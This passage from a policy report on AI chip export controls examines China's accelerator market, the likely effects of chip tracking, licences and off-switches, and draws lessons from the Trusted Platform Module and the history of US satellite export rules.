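| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | About 380,000 | 19% |

IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators in total. The figures marked "about" follow from that total and each maker's share.

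Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, a drop of about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000, offsetting roughly half of Nvidia's loss. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia had about 64% of the market in the first half of 2025. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* puts its share for all of 2025 at 55%, so it must have been even lower in the second half, when Beijing halted H20 sales. The timing is consistent with an effect from the security campaign or with a purchasing policy unrelated to tracking.

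IDC counts chips, so its numbers give a weak chip for running finished models the same weight as a powerful one for training them. It also did not say which Nvidia products it included, or whether it counted smuggled ones. Jensen Huang has put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, which is hard to reconcile with 678,000 shipments unless he means only its most capable products. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026.

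Tiahrt presents Huawei's growth as evidence that China is "flooding the market". The growth figure covers only shipments inside China, during a period that ended before any American law required tracking, so it cannot show that tracking drove customers in other countries to Huawei.

### What limits Chinese production

Huawei depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC must work without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits onto silicon. It gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does with comparable technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 units of its main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026 but still expected demand to exceed supply.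 The chip's price reportedly rose by about 20%.

SMIC plans to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* still identified the best lithography machines as a bottleneck. The same article reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026. That total includes much simpler chips, so it is a poor guide to how many AI chips the company can make.

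AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. Schneider and Zhang list it and chipmaking equipment among the things Chinese negotiators would value more than access to the H20. This ranking is plausible because a shipment of H20s adds a fixed amount of computing power, while memory and equipment let China keep producing its own chips.

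Domestic chips have made more progress in running AI models than in training them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. By April 2026 DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei hardware, which brought Huawei large orders, but the H200 remained better for training than any Chinese alternative. As of July 2026, Beijing allowed some H200s for training but asked companies to use Chinese chips first for running models.

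### What tracking added to the export controls

Tracking could affect China's supply chain by making customers less willing to buy American chips or by making Chinese companies better able to build their own. There is much better evidence for the first effect.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) explicitly cited tracking, and H20 sales stopped within about a month. This is the strongest evidence for the view that early governance measures hasten China's independence in chips. Beijing acted before any tracking law passed, so the proposal alone seems to have done harm.

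However, several parts of the Chinese government had reasons to use the issue. Schneider and Zhang suggest that security officials already distrusted foreign technology, industrial officials wanted to steer orders towards Huawei, and diplomats wanted to avoid having to give Washington a concession in return for the H20. They also think the campaign may have been meant to push Nvidia to fight the tracking bill. In the same month, two members of Trump's cabinet publicly dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply.

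The later history of the H200 suggests that tracking played a smaller role in Beijing's import limits. Beijing kept most H200s out even though no American law required a location check on them and Nvidia's optional software could not collect signed evidence from that generation of chips. It then relaxed the limits between March and July 2026, while the Chip Security Act was advancing in Congress, because Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand. If fear of tracking had been the main reason for the limits, Beijing should have tightened them during those months.

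China's official complaints had also changed by July 2026, when its embassy in Washington responded to the Act and its two companion bills by condemning "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The statement quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) does not mention back doors or remote shutdown.

The events of 2025 may still have done lasting damage to trust. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) lists both cybersecurity and industrial protection among Beijing's concerns a year later. But private companies do not seem very worried. By October 2026, an unofficial seller in mainland China could ask more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The tracking proposals probably brought the H20 halt forward and strengthened the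 case for keeping American chips out of sensitive institutions, but the export controls and China's industrial policy better explain the wider shift to domestic chips.

There is little reason to think that chip tracking improves China's ability to make its own chips. A location check does not give SMIC better lithography machines or more memory. Tracking could help indirectly if it led customers to buy from Huawei instead, but in 2026 Huawei already had more orders than it could fill, so extra orders would not have raised that year's output. Over several years, assured demand might justify more factories, although the export controls and Beijing's purchasing rules already assured much of that demand.

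SMIC's expansion also started too early for tracking to have caused it. By May 2026 the company had been adding advanced capacity for more than a year, so the work began before the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025. Huawei's plans came after the summons and could have been a response to it. In September 2025 Huawei intended to double production of its Ascend 910C to 600,000 in 2026, according to Philenews' *Huawei διπλασιάζει την παραγωγή AI τσιπ προκαλώντας την Nvidia*. But it could plan this only because the manufacturing capacity was already being added.

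Tracking could also increase demand for Chinese chips by cutting off the unofficial supply of Nvidia chips. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China, sold there unofficially for more than 20 million yuan in October 2026. If location checks stopped that trade, some buyers would turn to Huawei, whether or not they objected to tracking. The export controls would be responsible for this shift, because hiring more inspectors to enforce them would have the same result.

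Future evidence may be even harder to interpret, because Congress is likely to pass the Chip Security Act together with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would further restrict chipmaking tools, which would directly affect China's ability to build its own chips. If Chinese purchases fell after all three became law, it would be hard to attribute the drop to tracking.

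### A location check, a licence and an off-switch

An optional location check should have the smallest effect on Chinese buyers. A company that distrusts the check can choose not to install the software, and a company that bought its chips legally has little reason to hide which country they are in. The check would still worry military and government users, but Beijing already bars them from buying the H200. The reaction in 2025 suggests the main danger is that Chinese officials who want to discourage companies from buying American chips could present the check as a step towards remote control.

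A mandatory operating licence would justify that fear. Export controls can cut off new deliveries, but the chips already in China keep working. If the US government stopped renewing 90-day licences, any chip without a spare licence would stop working within three months.

A Chinese company might accept this risk. If there were a 10% chance each year that Washington would permanently stop renewals, a chip meant to last five years would work for about 3.9 years on average, a loss of 22%. Firms that pay three times last year's price for an H200 server would probably tolerate that. The Chinese government has more reason to refuse, because every company's licences could lapse at once, most likely during a crisis when the country needed the chips. It would want enough domestic capacity to replace those chips, and a licence would give it a stronger reason to subsidise that capacity than the H20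 affair did.

An off-switch built into the silicon would put more pressure on China to make its own chips. Chinese planners might expect a state laboratory to find a way around a firmware licence, but Petrie's design, with thousands of separate checks on each chip, is meant to make that impractical. If a new chip takes two to four years to design, China could use that warning to stockpile chips without the switch and complete the expansion that SMIC has already planned.

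A built-in off-switch might have little effect on legal Chinese purchases, because designers would put it in their newest chips, which the United States does not let China buy. Customers in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia would have the most reason to object, because they buy American chips legally but might not trust Washington to keep them running. Transformer reports the concern that even location checks could make Huawei more attractive to buyers abroad, though it notes that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. Huawei cannot fill its orders at home, so it has few chips to offer those customers. If SMIC's expansion succeeds, that could change before the first chips with a built-in off-switch go on sale.

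## The Trusted Platform Module: a security chip standard and its Chinese rival

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small processor that protects cryptographic keys and is present in most personal computers. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium whose members have included Intel, IBM and Microsoft, writes the standard for it. PC makers have used TPMs widely since 2003, and the TCG has since completely redesigned the standard. China designed its own version of this Western chip more than a decade before anyone proposed tracking AI accelerators. The TPM's history is long enough to show how an early design persists and what happens when a rival state wants a different one.

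### What the module does

A TPM has little memory, so it keeps most of its keys encrypted on the computer's disk. When a program needs a key, the TPM decrypts it with a root key, checks that the key belongs to this module, checks the user's password and then loads it (Osborn and Challener, 2013). The root key stays inside the TPM, so a thief who copies the disk can't use the keys on any other computer.

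The TPM also records which software a computer has started. Before each program starts, the one already running calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes, and sends it to the TPM. Software cannot write directly to the register that holds the record. Instead, the TPM calculates a new value from the old one:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new fingerprint)

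If a computer starts its firmware, then a boot loader, then an operating system, the register's final value depends on all three and on their order. An altered boot loader would produce a different final value, and no program that starts afterwards could restore the expected one. The register stays the same size however many programs start.

For remote attestation, the verifier supplies an unpredictable number. The TPM signs it together with the register values, and the verifier compares those values with the expected ones.

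Unlike secure boot, the TPM does not block unapproved software. It accepts whatever fingerprints it receives, so the record is only as reliable as the first program in the chain. The standard also does not require protection against physical attack. According to *History of the TPM*, a 2015 book chapter by Will Arthur, David Challener and Kenneth Goldman, the TCG left this protection to manufacturers so that they could compete on it.

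### How one algorithm became hard to remove

Version 1.2 of the TPM used the hash function SHA-1 throughout. When the TCG chose it in the early 2000s, SHA-1 was the strongest commercial option that would fit in a cheap chip. Around 2005, as PC makers were starting to adopt version 1.2, cryptographers found a faster way to produce two inputs with the same hash. It reduced the work from about 2⁸⁰ calculations to 2⁶³, a factor of about 131,000.

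This did not make existing modules useless. The Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* found that, except in one signing command, the module usually mixed random values into data before hashing it, which protected it from the new technique. The TCG was assessing its own design, but despite this result it immediately started work on replacing SHA-1, because attacks on an algorithm only improve with time.

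Replacing SHA-1 meant changing how the TPM encrypts its data structures. The designers of the first TPM had kept each structure within 256 bytes so that RSA, the chip's public-key cipher, could encrypt it in a single operation. SHA-1 fingerprints take up 20 bytes, but those of its successor, SHA-256, take up 32, so the structures no longer fit. Longer RSA keys would have made the chip slower and more expensive. Version 2.0 therefore encrypts the data with a faster cipher and uses RSA only to encrypt that cipher's short key.

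The TCG had also kept all the existing commands when it moved from version 1.1b to 1.2, so that older software would still run. This required special cases that complicated the standard. The TCG started over for version 2.0, and software written for 1.2 needs changes to work with the new modules.

Version 2.0 makes its algorithms replaceable, a property called algorithm agility. Each data structure includes a number that identifies its algorithm, and a public registry lists what the numbers mean. A verifier that receives a report can look up the number and apply the right check. The TCG can add an algorithm by adding an entry to the registry, without redesigning the standard.

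The approach seems to work. Changing the hash function had required a new generation of the standard, but the Trusted Computing Group later needed only a revision of version 2.0, revision 185, to add two algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. However, being able to replace an algorithm in the standard doesn't guarantee that it can be replaced in a chip. A typical TPM supports only a few hash functions, and one already in a PC can get another only if its maker supplies a firmware update and the chip has room for it.

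Flexibility also makes it harder to know what a compliant module guarantees. DIN (2014), the German standards institute, objected that version 2.0 set no minimum key length and left many commands optional. The TCG addresses this with separate profiles that specify what each type of device must support. Its PC profile requires SHA-256 but still requires the older SHA-1 as well, so a verifier has to reject reports that rely on SHA-1. A standard for AI chips would need somebody with the authority to retire weak algorithms as well as add new ones, perhaps the same parties that approve updates in the flexHEG design.

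### Sixteen years from the weakness to Windows 11

| Date | Event | Years since the 2005 finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Version 1.2 becomes an international standard | 4 |
| April 2014 | The TCG announces version 2.0 | 9 |
| June 2015 | National standards bodies approve version 2.0 | 10 |
| July 2016 | Microsoft requires version 2.0 in new PC models for Windows 10 | 11 |
| October 2021 | Windows 11 requires version 2.0 | 16 |

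More than half of this time passed before version 2.0 was available. Replacing hardware quickly would not have helped during those nine years, because new computers would still have had the old design. If a standard for AI chips took as long to replace, and a new generation of chips came out every two years, at least four generations would ship with the known weakness.

After 2014, the delay was mostly in adoption. Windows releases from Vista through Windows 10 all worked with TPM 1.2, so PC owners had little reason to care which TPM version they had. Microsoft planned to require TPM 2.0 from January 2015 in PCs certified for Windows 8.1, but made it optional in December 2014. The July 2016 rule applied only to new models.

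Windows 11, by contrast, gave owners of existing PCs a reason to act. Some only had to switch on a version 2.0 module that the manufacturer had left disabled, while others needed a firmware update or a new computer. According to Digital Trends, manufacturers could still ask Microsoft for approval to ship certain special-purpose and custom systems without an active TPM.

A chip manufacturer could apply similar pressure by supplying new software only to accelerators with up-to-date security. The pressure would work best on owners who need the new software, since others could ignore the requirement and keep the old version, as many PC owners could by staying on Windows 10.

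Some users also had good reasons to prefer version 1.2. DIN wrote that it met the German government's requirements for owners' control of their devices, while version 2.0 did not. A version 2.0 module was already on when the owner received it, and the owner could not switch it off completely or control all of its keys. DIN warned that German government computers might come under "alien control", and asked for version 1.2 to be kept and maintained.

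The international bodies kept the old version of the standard for a while. They confirmed its third part, ISO/IEC (2009), in February 2017, and said that the second part, ISO/IEC (2009), would remain available through 2025 to give users time to adapt. An old version can therefore survive because the new one takes something away from its users. The same could happen with AI chips if the first stage only reports a chip's location and the second lets a government stop the chip. Buyers would then have a reason to defend the first stage, even if they had disliked it at first.

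### One interface in several forms

TPMs went from hardware to firmware, the opposite of most roadmaps for AI chips. The first TPMs were separate chips on the computer's main circuit board. By the time version 1.2 became an international standard, the Trusted Computing Group (2009) described the module as either a stand-alone or an integrated component. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm later delivered version 2.0 as firmware that runs in a protected area of the main processor.

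| Form | Where it runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | Its own package on the circuit board | Has its own tamper resistance | Costs more, and the rest of the board may be unprotected |
| Integrated circuit | Part of another chip | Needs no separate package | The standard does not require tamper resistance |
| Firmware | A protected area of the main processor | Adds no parts to the computer | Shares a processor with other code |
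| Virtual module | Software in a cloud provider's data centre | Each rented machine can have one | The customer has to trust the provider |

Cost explains much of this order. The first designers had to keep the module very cheap, and a firmware version needs no extra chip. But it must run in a protected area of the processor, which ordinary PC processors generally lacked in 2003. AI accelerators already have programmable processors and secure boot, so their manufacturers can start with firmware.

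The separate chip has been the most secure form of TPM, but it has had flaws. In 2017 researchers found that widely used code from Infineon, a German chipmaker, had generated weak keys in some of its TPMs. Infineon supplied firmware updates, but these could not strengthen existing keys, so owners also had to replace the weak ones. In 2021 a security firm showed that attackers could defeat a well-protected module through weaker parts of the same computer. Dedicated security hardware on an AI chip would also need updates, and it would protect the chip only if the surrounding components were secure too.

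The common interface let Microsoft require version 2.0 without specifying a form, and the same programs can use every form. A law on AI chips could similarly specify what a signed report must contain. Manufacturers could produce the report with firmware at first and with dedicated circuits later, while regulators kept using the same software to request and check it. This is probably the most useful idea a staged roadmap could take from the TPM.

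If every form satisfies the rule, however, a manufacturer has little reason to offer anything better than the cheapest. Regulators could reduce this problem by grading the forms. TPM makers normally supply a certificate that shows a module is genuine, and a similar certificate for an AI chip could also record how well the manufacturer had protected the chip. Regulators could then match security to the setting, following CNAS's rule.

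### Why China made its own module

In *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*, Ye dates China's ban on foreign TPMs to 1999, four years before the first widely used TPM existed. ECIPE's *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*, an entry in the think tank's database of trade restrictions, helps explain the early date. China began requiring state certification for encryption products in 1999, and in 2007 the regulator began treating TPMs as products whose core function is encryption. Reportedly, only Chinese-owned companies could get the certificate in practice, so foreign companies could no longer make or sell TPMs in China.

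Chinese alternatives had begun to appear by then. In 2005 the computer maker Lenovo launched the Hengzhi chip, which was similar to a TPM but did not follow the TCG's standard. According to Verdict, the Chinese government designed it. In 2006 China set up a group to develop trusted computing based on its own intellectual property, and in December 2007 it published a specification for what became the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), a later Chinese standard, defines the TCM as a hardware module that provides cryptographic functions and protected storage. The module uses Chinese algorithms, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption.

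SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, attributes the Chinese programme to security concerns, which are understandable because a foreign TPM holds a computer's most sensitive keys in a chip that its owner cannot easily inspect. The emphasis on intellectual property suggests that China also wanted to build up its own industry. China developed its own module even though nothing in the TPM standard lets a foreign government locate a computer or turn it off, so even a purely protective foreign component can lead a rival state to build an alternative. China's basic restrictions on foreign encryption are older than the TPM, so the TPM did not cause them.

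This policy inconvenienced Chinese PC users. When Microsoft released Windows 11, many could not install it because their computers had no TPM. Ye quotes a Weibo user who complained that Dell left the module out of laptops sold in China to comply with government policy. A new Encryption Law had taken effect in January 2020, and AEB's *Import and export of commercial encryption products in China* describes a subsequent list of products that need import licences. Whatever the law changed for TPMs, many Chinese PCs still lacked one almost two years later.

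### Shared algorithms, separate suppliers

Version 2.0 made it much easier to combine the two systems, because the TCG could add Chinese algorithms to its registry. The TCG's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) lists SM2, SM3 and SM4. In January 2020 the TCG changed its reference for SM3 to an international standard published in 2018, so SM3 had by then gained formal acceptance outside China. *tpm2 add SM3 and SM4 support*, a patch in a Chinese software project, adds two of these algorithms to open-source code for version 2.0. The patch shows that developers in China have worked with the international design as well as the TCM, though it is little evidence of how many products use the algorithms.

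China also formally supported version 2.0. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted in favour, including China, the United States and Russia but not Germany.

That vote did not open China's market to foreign modules. Less than five months later, *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a slide deck presented in Washington, stated that companies could not lawfully sell foreign encryption products in China. It listed TPM chips among the products that needed Chinese certification. Software and firmware were exempt, which suggests that the rule might not have applied to a TPM implemented in either form.

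But Chinese companies could make modules to the international design. The TCG has assigned manufacturer numbers to at least two, Nationz and Sinosun. China could therefore use the TCG's interface while keeping control over who supplied the chips.

Products for the Chinese market now reflect both standards. According to Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, the company does not support the built-in TPM in one of its servers in mainland China, but customers there can add a card with either a TCM or a TPM. In 2023, foreign makers of printers and copiers opposed a draft Chinese standard that would have required TCMs in some of their products, because replacing their TPMs would be too expensive. The final version, published in September 2024, made the TCM optional.

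The two systems have converged slowly and only in part. They now share some algorithms, and some equipment can take either module, but China still has its own specification, which it revised in 2022, and its own certification rules. Nearly 17 years passed between China's first specification and the decision to make its module optional in office equipment.

### What transfers to AI chips

A shared report format with replaceable algorithms would be useful in a treaty on AI. The United States could sign its chips' reports with American algorithms and China could use SM2, while inspectors from both countries used the same software to read them. Agreeing on this format early would be much easier than reconciling two incompatible ones later, but a common format would not make either side believe the other's reports.

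The TPM is a weaker guide to how buyers would react to controls. It mainly protects owners from thieves and malicious software, so owners usually have no reason to attack it. Even so, the Trusted Computing Group struggled to interest people in it. In the organisation's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), Dave Grawrock, who chaired the group that wrote the standard, recalls having to persuade people to understand the module and try it. *History of the TPM* describes TPMs as mostly invisible to users until shortly before 2015, because few compelling programs needed them. An operating licence for an AI chip would be harder to promote, since it restricts the buyer.

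After complaints from privacy groups, the TCG added direct anonymous attestation to version 1.2 of the TPM standard. This method lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. Export enforcement, however, requires identifying individual chips, because an official has to know which one has gone missing. The anonymous method might still suit a treaty that only required proof that a data centre was using approved chips.

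The TPM standard leaves out physical attacks, so years of successful use in PCs are little evidence of how well a similar module would withstand a smuggler or a state laboratory.

China's speed in producing the TCM is also a poor guide to how quickly it could replace American accelerators. The TCM specification came out within two years of the group's creation, but a cheap security chip does not need the most advanced factories. An AI accelerator needs fast memory and very precise manufacturing, which still limit Chinese production. The TCM is a much better precedent for the guarantee processor in Aarne and Petrie's treaty design, in which each bloc would make its own small security chip to a common specification. Chinese companies are already on the TCG's list of TPM makers, so China could probably produce its own chip for that design long before it could match Nvidia's accelerators.

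## American satellites after 1999: export rules and foreign suppliers

China built an alternative to the TPM because it distrusted a foreign chip. Export rules can also drive away customers in friendly countries. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt, who opposes the Chip Security Act, writes in Townhall about a law he voted for in 1998. It put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, and European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. Tiahrt argues that new requirements for AI chips would repeat the mistake. The American share of the satellite market did fall after the rules took effect in 1999, but it recovered while they were still in force.

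### How satellites became munitions

The State Department controls exports of weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), while the Commerce Department controls products with both civilian and military uses. According to The Space Review, an online magazine, State controlled everything related to satellite manufacturing before 1992. Commerce took over commercial communications satellites in 1996.

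That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would insure more launches, and engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate. The Defense Department later concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause. Members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules, although the engineers' advice was mainly about the rocket, which the satellite's export licence did not cover.

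In October 1998, *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999* moved satellites back to the State Department's export control list, along with related items such as fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. For launches outside NATO and other major allied countries, the exporter had to tell the Defense Department in advance about every meeting with the launch company and pay for officials to monitor the work. State's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) also required the department's approval before an exporter could send technical data to an insurer. The Commerce Department had 90 days to act on an application, but State's reviews had no deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*.

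ITAR also restricted how foreign manufacturers could resell satellites containing American parts. In *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State explain that under Commerce's rules, a foreign company can normally re-export a satellite freely if controlled American parts make up less than 25% of its value. ITAR has no such threshold. If a French company put one $10,000 ITAR-controlled American part, worth 0.01% of the price, into a $100 million satellite, it needed American permission to sell the satellite to another country.

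### Why buyers avoided American parts

Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020) reports that the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. The first launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. The satellites' main attraction was access to Chinese rockets, which American rules made very hard to use for satellites with American parts. European suppliers also replaced individual components. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), conducted with the Commerce Department, describes a star tracker, a sensor that works out which way a satellite is facing. Its maker reportedly replaced the American components with French ones after the European Space Agency spent a year studying ITAR's effects.

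Buyers were mostly avoiding delay and uncertainty, since State denied less than 1% of licence applications from 2003 to 2006. In the Air Force study, American companies still reported that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those years, mainly through slow processing. The agreements they needed before giving technical assistance to foreign customers took more than three months on average.

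CSIS's *Preserving America’s Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) gives two early examples. A European satellite builder turned to European and Japanese suppliers for $50 million of electronic modules because an American company was slow to get a licence even to bid. A major Canadian operator told American manufacturers that it would stop buying their satellites.

Some American companies turned down sales themselves. One company described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) refused to sell magnets to a Canadian firm because, it said, it could not tell whether the rules covered them. Another said it was "the supplier of last choice" for its customers in allied countries.

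Small suppliers had the most difficulty. Compliance cost the main contractors about 1% of their foreign sales but cost makers of simpler parts and materials almost 8%. CEPA, a think tank that cites the satellite case in the debate over AI chips, notes that some smaller component suppliers left the business.

The estimates of lost sales come from companies that wanted looser rules, and nobody can observe lost sales directly. Even if the $2.35 billion figure is accurate, it was equivalent to only about 1% of the American space industry's revenue over the four years, but 17% of its foreign sales.

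### How far the American share fell

The Air Force study measured the American share in several ways.

| What the share measures | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Number of commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, counting only those in geosynchronous orbit | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

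Most older communications satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, but in the late 1990s American manufacturers also built large groups of satellites for low orbits, such as the Iridium telephone network. These temporarily raised the American share, so the last row is probably the best guide to competition for ordinary foreign customers. It shows a fall of 10 percentage points, about half the fall in the other two rows. The Space Review gives a steeper drop, from an average of 83% of commercial satellite manufacturing to 50%, but does not attribute all of it to the export rules.

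The timing also makes the rules look less important. Hoffner points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often at least three years after the order. If the delay was three years, all satellites launched by the end of 2001 were ordered before the rules took effect. Yet more than half of the fall in both revenue share and geosynchronous share had happened by the end of that year. Many of the satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were also ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied to them. The new rules could have delayed launches of satellites already ordered, but they could not have affected the original choice of manufacturer.

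A slump in telecommunications is a better explanation for part of the early decline. Iridium and its competitor Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a planned group of satellites. However, worldwide revenue from building satellites barely changed before adjusting for inflation, averaging $10.4 billion a year in 1996–1998 and $10.2 billion in 2002–2006. To reduce the American share, the slump had to hurt American manufacturers more than European ones. This is plausible, because American companies had supplied most of the low-orbit satellites.

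European governments were also investing directly in their commercial satellite makers, while the American government mostly supported its industry by buying satellites for its own use. European companies introduced three new basic satellite models in the five years before the Air Force study, but American companies had introduced none since 1999. CSIS also lists exchange rates and new suppliers as causes. Europe invested partly in reaction to ITAR, so the effects of the investment and the export rules are hard to separate, but Europe had wanted its own space industry long before 1999.

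Studies that blame ITAR usually cover only the years before the recovery. Hoffner found that the American share of revenue was close to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under munitions rules. This is strong evidence against the claim that the rules permanently destroyed the industry's position, but weaker evidence that foreign customers came back, because the revenue figures included government satellites, at least up to 2006. A few expensive American military satellites could have raised the share without any foreign sales. The share might also have been higher without ITAR.

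### How independent the ITAR-free satellites were

The Spacebus 4000, made by Alcatel's successor Thales Alenia Space, was the best-selling satellite marketed as ITAR-free. According to Hoffner, a State Department investigation found that it had never been ITAR-free. American suppliers, including Aeroflex in New York, had sold parts for it without the necessary export licences, and the government later fined them. By 2013 Thales had dropped its whole ITAR-free range, and almost nobody was selling such satellites when the rules changed the following year.

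Removing every American part from a satellite was therefore harder than the advertising suggested, but European companies did become more independent in particular components. By 2002 they had taken the lead in travelling wave tubes, which amplify a satellite's signals. In the Commerce survey, 257 organisations said export rules had encouraged foreign companies to avoid American space products or design them out, and 128 said the rules had helped create foreign competitors. American parts makers could keep losing business in this way even if American companies kept selling complete satellites, so overall market share can hide serious damage to these suppliers.

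### Why Congress changed its mind

In the defence act for fiscal year 2010, Congress asked the Departments of Defense and State to assess the risk of loosening the rules. Their final report in 2012 concluded that most commercial communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites were no longer critical to national security. Other countries sold equivalents, and among countries with a space industry, only the United States treated all commercial satellites as munitions.

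The rules also took up officials' time with low-risk work. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions, and denied or returned only about six. For launches in Russia, the 1998 law required manufacturers to guard a special table for holding the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket, but did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian rocket engine.

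The 1998 law had taken away the president's authority to move satellites to Commerce's list. Congress returned that authority in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, except for exports to China, North Korea and similar countries (Liang, 2012, *Satellite Controls*). The new rules took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after the old ones.

Hoffner thinks ITAR-free satellites were a popular argument for reform but not its main cause. Defence spending on space was falling, which made commercial sales more important to the industry, and keeping the ban on China made the change politically safe. Under the two departments' proposed plan, a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a licence to go to China, and officials would normally refuse it. Customers who had bought ITAR-free satellites to launch on Chinese rockets therefore gained little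 from the reform.

### How well the comparison fits AI chips

Satellites were much easier to replace than advanced AI chips are. By 2002 more than a dozen countries had well-developed space programmes, and a European builder could swap American parts for European ones while keeping most of its design. A company that objects to a check on an Nvidia chip has to replace the whole accelerator, and Huawei has few to spare. This lack of alternatives may not last. An analyst quoted by Space Daily expects Chinese chips to sell around the world once they are competitive, and thinks American companies would then struggle to win customers back.

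The satellite rules mainly drove away allies, who already had capable manufacturers and less restrictive export laws. Chinese operators also stopped choosing satellites covered by American rules, but the law was meant to keep technology from China. A location requirement for AI chips would affect many companies in countries such as Malaysia, which are neither close allies nor rivals. If the United States and the allied countries that make advanced chips required the same check, those companies could avoid it only by buying from China or using older chips. They would be less likely to leave than satellite buyers were, but their departure would do more harm, because switching to Huawei would strengthen the rival that the controls are meant to restrain, while switching to Alcatel strengthened an ally.

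The satellite rules also restricted sales without adding a control to the satellite. The closest equivalent for AI chips is a limit on exports, such as the country caps in the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework. SpaceWar reported that some American lawmakers feared those caps would push countries towards Chinese chips. A location check is less of a burden than an export limit if the software runs automatically and the buyer does not have to wait for an official.

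An operating licence would be closer to ITAR, because the owner would still need American permission after the sale. Chip owners would depend on that permission more than satellite owners did, because they would need it to keep the chip running rather than to resell it. If renewing a 90-day licence took as long as getting a technical assistance agreement approved in the mid-2000s, the chip would stop even if its owner applied for renewal on the day the current licence began. The satellite case suggests that buyers would worry about such delays even if the regulator approved nearly every application.

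The precedent therefore does not support Tiahrt's broad claim that chip-security requirements will drive customers to foreign suppliers. A narrower version holds up well: if one country makes buyers wait for unpredictable permissions on a product that others can supply, some will buy elsewhere, and small component makers may never recover. This is a good argument against a slow, unilateral operating licence, especially once other countries sell competitive chips, but a poor one against a quick location check that allied governments also require.

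Tiahrt is also right that writing the satellite controls into law made them very hard to correct. The Chip Security Act's waiver and flexible choice of methods would partly avoid this problem. A later licensing law would need similar flexibility. Without it, officials who found that the law was driving away allied customers would again have to wait for Congress to change it.
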